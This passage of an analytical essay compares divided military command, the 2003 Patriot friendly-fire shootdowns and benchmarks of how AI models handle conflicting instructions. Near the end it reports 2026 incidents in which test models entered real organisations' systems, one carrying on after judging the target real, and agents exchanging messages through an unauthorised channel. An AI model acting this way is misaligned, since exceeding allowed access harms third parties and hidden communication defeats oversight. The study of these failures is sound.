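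One way to avoid the trouble is to use fewer agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at much lower cost. A single agent could assign drones from one control room, but it would be less useful to drones that had lost contact with that room.

### Instructions with a stated ranking

Developers already expect AI models to receive conflicting instructions. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions, called a system message, and users type their own. When the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the company's instructions, which resembles a two-level chain of command.

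In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models would follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting requirements. They added six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering only in English or only in French, to 100 writing tasks. Each requirement in a pair took a turn as the higher-ranking one, which made 1,200 test cases. The models followed a single requirement 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two requirements conflicted, they followed only the higher-ranking one 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model.

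When Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message with no ranking, every model favoured small letters over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. Other preferences varied by model. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, strongly favoured texts of under 50 words, while a small Llama model from Meta favoured texts of over 300. When the requirements were ranked, such preferences often overrode the ranking, so the content of an order could matter more than who had given it. Some replies mixed the two requirements, for example by writing in both languages, which satisfied neither.

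The models mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies when the company's requirement was in the system message and the user's was in the user's message. Even when GPT-4o pointed out a conflict, about half its replies satisfied neither instruction, though it followed the lower-ranking one less than 1% of the time. Labelling the requirements and stating which took priority helped much more. GPT-4o-mini then followed the higher-ranking one in up to 80.7% of cases.

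These models were from 2024, and the results with named users below suggest that later ones are much better at short rankings. Longer rankings are still hard. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models up to 12 levels of authority in 853 coding and instruction-following tasks, and the leading models got only about 40% right. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on that test fell steadily as levels were added, and that it dropped by about eight points when the researchers expressed the same order of authority as scores instead of ranks.

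The second result is worrying for joint forces. Services use different titles for the same rank, and in 1941 the Army and the Navy in Hawaii numbered their alert levels in opposite directions. An agent that handles one notation well may do worse with another that means the same thing.

### Named principals who disagree

System and user messages come through different channels, whereas two commanders might use the same one. Yang and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of two commanders by giving the model requests from several named people, each with a job title and a level of authority from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive tells the model to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model had to list which requests it accepted and refused, then carry out the accepted ones.

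The researchers scored how well each model chose which requests to accept. The score falls if the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 had scored 94.5, but its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 57.1 and 74.4.

The models carried out the work less reliably when people's requests conflicted, even though every case had a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol met the requirements 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The rate fell less for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 91.2%, and much more for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from 86% to 62%.

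*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people, lists other ways an assistant can fail. It may favour the person with less authority, settle similar disputes inconsistently, or apply the ranking correctly but overlook what the organisation wanted. A perfectly obedient agent could fail in this last way if, for example, it followed an admiral's outdated order over a captain's urgent correction.

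Recognising authority was artificially easy in these tests. The software put each person's name and request into a single message, so the name was the model's only evidence of who was speaking. Yang and colleagues recommend that deployed systems check permissions outside the model and record where each instruction came from. Such checks could solve the problem the pilots had at Desert One, where they did not recognise who had authority, but could not settle which of two genuine commanders should prevail.

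The most important case for divided command is two commanders of equal rank. Yang and colleagues' test of conflicting instructions does not cover this case, because its correct answers depend on a ranking. The nearest evidence is the part of *Control Illusion* in which the two requirements had no ranking, where the models often chose according to strong preferences about content. If the same held for a drone fleet, the content of the orders could decide a dispute between services, regardless of which service had the greater need.

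### Differences from a military force

Most of these tests involve office work, coding or the format of a piece of writing. Anyone can see and correct an answer in the wrong language, but a drone in the wrong place may go unnoticed for hours. Military orders also seldom conflict as plainly as an instruction to answer in English and another to answer in French. Officers could disagree, for example, about whether Short could have obeyed every part of the War Department's warning.

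The runs were short. Geng and colleagues tested single replies, as did Yang and colleagues in their test of conflicting instructions. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per trial. Some tests do not let the model act. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test of ranked instructions, gave the model prewritten tool commands instead of letting it choose its own in a changing environment.

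Few of the tests included an adversary. The main exception was the salary test, in which other AI models played users who lied about their authority. A real enemy could jam the link between two agents, imitate a commander or study which order a model tends to prefer. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how well an agent would recognise authority in war. They may understate how well agents would coordinate, because most of these experiments used general-purpose models, whereas a military developer could train agents on its own procedures and force them to disclose what they know.

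*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that groups of agents often fail in ways similar to human teams but can fail more often. The hidden-profile results for GPT-4.1 fit that description. The scores for the best models of 2026 on named users do not clearly fit it, and Yang and colleagues did not give people the same test.

### Two orders for one drone

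Suppose a patrol drone can watch one sector at a time during six hours of darkness. The naval commander orders it to search the northern sector all night, and the air force commander orders it to do the same in the eastern sector. A hostile boat will cross one of the two sectors at some point, with a 60% chance of crossing the northern one and a 40% chance of crossing the eastern one. If the drone is watching the right sector at the time, it has an 80% chance of seeing the boat. These numbers are invented, and neither commander knows where the boat will go.

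| What the drone does | Chance of seeing the boat |
|---|---|
| Obeys the Navy and searches the north | 48% |
| Obeys the Air Force and searches the east | 32% |
| Spends half the night in each sector | 40% |
| Searches midway between the two sectors | 0% |
| Waits two hours for an answer, then searches the north | 32% |
| Searches the north while it waits, then moves east after two hours | 37% |
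| Refuses both orders and stays at base | 0% |

Models in the experiments often obeyed one side. Whether the drone chose the better sector might depend on the ranking or on the model's own preferences. The blended replies in *Control Illusion* correspond to the third and fourth rows. Dividing the night is a reasonable compromise, though it disobeys both commanders. If the drone averages the two directions, it satisfies neither commander and finds nothing. Asking is sensible, but it wastes much less time if the drone does something useful while it waits. Refusal is closest to the behavior of the models that withheld information from people entitled to it.

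A stated ranking would make the choice easy. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a separate AI planner that reads the requests first and applies a fixed order of authority. It tells the working agent to follow the person with the highest authority, follow others where their requests are compatible, and defer the rest. If the Navy ranked higher, the drone would search the north and put off the eastern search. It could still obey an air force request to report every hour, which would not interfere. But the planner's instructions require the agent always to follow users with the highest authority. Read literally, this would require the drone to obey both commanders if they ranked equally, which it cannot do.

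The table leaves out what the commanders believe. If the drone searches the north without telling the air force commander, he will think the east is covered, just as Short thought the Navy was searching the ocean. The conflict between orders then leaves a gap in coverage that he doesn't know about. If he knew, he might send a second drone, and with both sectors covered the chance of seeing the boat would be 80%.

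Reporting the conflict could therefore help more than resolving it well. Choosing the north over the east raises the chance by 16 points, but telling the other commander raises it by another 32 points if he has a spare drone. The models in *Control Illusion* rarely reported a conflict unprompted. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every model to list the requests it refused, and a patrol agent could send the same kind of list to both commanders before takeoff.

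## Automated weapons and AI agents in use under divided responsibility

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Army's main air and missile defence system, Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18. Patriot was highly automated, and more than one service had authority over it at the time. It followed fixed rules and could not discuss orders, so it was much simpler than the language models in recent experiments. But it could classify a target and fire without a person's approval, and it did so in a real war.

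### How Patriot chose its targets

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot missile system, which has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to take part in every step.

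By 2003, Patriot's main job was stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Over 30 days, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and at least eight engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

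With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the engagements by American batteries hit friendly aircraft, based on the 11 engagements that Hawley (2007) counted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier report for the Army. A crew that knew these proportions would have had good reason to doubt any target that did not look exactly like a ballistic missile.

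### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery as the aircraft began to descend. The battery sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. They had complied with their rules of engagement, and the Tornado had kept to the published speed and height for returning aircraft.

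An American general in Qatar had overall command of the war. Below him, an American air commander in Saudi Arabia was responsible for coordinating the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. In Hawley's 2017 account, the Air Force instead had operational control of Patriot units. Both descriptions may be right, since these terms cover different powers. The arrangement resembled the one in northern Iraq in 1994, where the air commander had only partial authority over the Army's helicopters.

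The people who planned the routes of returning aircraft and the people who commanded the batteries belonged to different parts of the force. But command was not divided as it was in Hawaii, because the general in Qatar could have settled a dispute. The inquiry also recorded no doubt about who could give orders to the battery.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The second column below is a judgement about each of them, not one of its findings.

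| Contributory factor | Would one officer in charge of both air routes and Patriots have helped? |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's likely ones | Only if he had known to ask for narrower criteria |
| The rules of engagement did not protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Perhaps |
| Crews had learned to fire early and trust the system | Probably not |
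| The battery was operating without a direct link to its headquarters | No, because the equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes | Perhaps |
| The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault | No |
| The routes for returning aircraft ignored the positions of the Patriots | Probably |
| Instructions for aircraft without working identification equipment were misleading | Perhaps |

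The division of responsibility shows most clearly in the route planning. The inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the batteries were and the range of their missiles.

The failed identification equipment was probably more important, because an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and the cockpit displays might not have shown it. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with failed equipment, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But there was no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any signal during its mission.

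This looks like a coverage gap. Several units could have noticed that the Tornado was not answering, but nobody seems to have had a firm duty to check every aircraft in the air and warn its crew. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended such a check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off.

The battery also lacked information from other units. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness throughout the air defences. Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis system did not have the links needed to routinely share and compare what they detected, although people assumed they did this. The board wrote that a battery could be "very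 much alone". Unlike Kimmel and Short, who could have found out what the other was doing by asking, the Patriot crew would have needed better equipment to get the information it lacked.

How much the crew could have done depends on how long they had. The RAF inquiry estimated that they had about a minute and judged that, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley's 2007 report puts the time for a decision at under ten seconds. The crew might have been able to check with the next battery if they had a minute, but they would hardly have had time to ask if they had only ten seconds.

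### The Navy jet

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two Navy jets were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of Central Command, the American headquarters for the region. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, then detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. The three reports made everyone more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

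Hawley gives a different account of the order. He says the officer at the centre told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley had led an Army study of the two incidents, and his team had read the documents from the official inquiries, so his version deserves serious weight. But he was writing 14 years later, in an essay that warned against trusting automation.

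If Hawley is right, the failure does not fit neatly into any of the five costs. The batteries recognised the officer's authority, received his order and obeyed it, but the order did more than he intended because its effect depended on a setting he did not have in mind. The Army and Navy in Hawaii numbered their alert levels in opposite orders, which created a similar hazard. An AI system might avoid this problem by telling the officer what an order will do before carrying it out, if there is time for him to reply.

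The agreement among the three sites was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added little evidence to the first.

The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. This made it clear who could authorise a launch, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack. Two services could reasonably disagree about whether to protect pilots in this way, because it put troops on the ground in more danger.

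### How much of the blame belongs to divided authority

The Patriot cases resemble a force under several principals in that one service supplied the batteries and crews while another had a say in when they could fire. But the instructions passed through human operators, and neither inquiry described a battery receiving conflicting orders.

Training and trust in the machine explain Patriot's friendly-fire problems at least as much as the command arrangements do. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had faded. In the briefing, the Army also asked for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft, which the helicopters and fighters in northern Iraq had lacked nine years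 earlier. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army's inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that this would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours while nothing happens and then correcting it within seconds. In a later test of new Patriot software, he and his colleagues found that lost radar tracks, broken network links and attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too frequent.

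The same kind of mistake can happen within one service. When the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, its crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The pilot at first thought the ship was firing at a drone.

A recent coalition case may be weak evidence about automated weapons. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced in March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters, whose six crew members all survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later relayed unconfirmed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. If those reports are correct, the mistake may have been a pilot's.

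### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had authorised. Desert One had the opposite problem, because secrecy rules kept useful information from a pilot who was entitled to it.

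OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) explains that Anthropic had been running exercises in which its Claude models looked for hidden information in simulated networks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left the systems connected.

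*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes three models that each entered a real organisation's systems and responded differently to signs that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company was probably real but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the company system it had entered was real and unrelated to the exercise.

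Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models to behave as intended. That reading favours Anthropic, but the facts partly support it, because the models' own principal had told them something false. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant Tyler also interpreted a worrying report to fit what he had been led to expect. But the models' own judgement mattered too, since one model stopped when the evidence contradicted its instructions and another continued.

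### Who was responsible for the boundary

Responsibility for keeping the models inside the test was divided. Irregular was involved in the test environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions. Anthropic also says it ran the models without the misuse filters and monitoring it normally uses for public versions, although the models kept their safety training. Once the network was open, containment depended mainly on the model stopping on its own.

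Someone needed to check that the network really was closed, and nobody did so effectively. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find the problem until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

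This is close to a coverage gap, which arises because each party thinks the task belongs to the other. The misunderstanding about the configuration suggests something similar, but it does not show what each company believed. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), so the public details come mainly from Anthropic.

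Occasional checks of the records would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36% chance. Testing the connection before each exercise would have been far easier, but neither company clearly had that job.

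Anthropic has since said that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible response to a gap between two parties. If Irregular does the same, and neither company relaxes because the other is checking, each will check the whole boundary.

These tests only partly resemble a force under several principals. As far as the reports show, Anthropic and Irregular both wanted the models kept inside the exercise and gave them no competing orders. The incidents are therefore better evidence about failures between partners with a shared aim than about failures between services with different aims.

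### Who may instruct or limit a military system

American rules have mostly addressed how much a person must decide rather than which person decides. Hawley wrote in 2017 that automated air defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if someone was sitting at the console. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two officers from different services could each exercise appropriate judgement and still give the same system conflicting orders.

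Someone has to settle that question separately for each weapon. Hawley's 2007 report describes command of Patriot as joint between the Army and the Air Force, and sometimes the Navy. After the two shootdowns, the Air Force's approval became decisive, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017. So one service can have the final word over another service's automated weapon, at least on a question as narrow as whether to launch.

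People outside the chain of command also set limits. Whoever wrote Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles had largely decided, before the war began, what a battery in Kuwait would treat as a threat. The crew could refuse to fire, but their training encouraged them to accept the computer's classification.

The supplier of an AI system may have more lasting influence, because it can keep filters and monitoring running after delivery. Anthropic, for example, could switch off its usual safeguards for its own tests. In a military system, the supplier, the service that owns the system and the joint commander might each control some of the limits. If a supplier's filter stops a patrol drone from following boats into a civilian harbour and nobody has told the naval commander, he will think the harbour is covered. One remedy, based on the RAF's proposed check after take-off, would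 be for the system to test before each patrol which limits are active and report the result to everyone relying on it.
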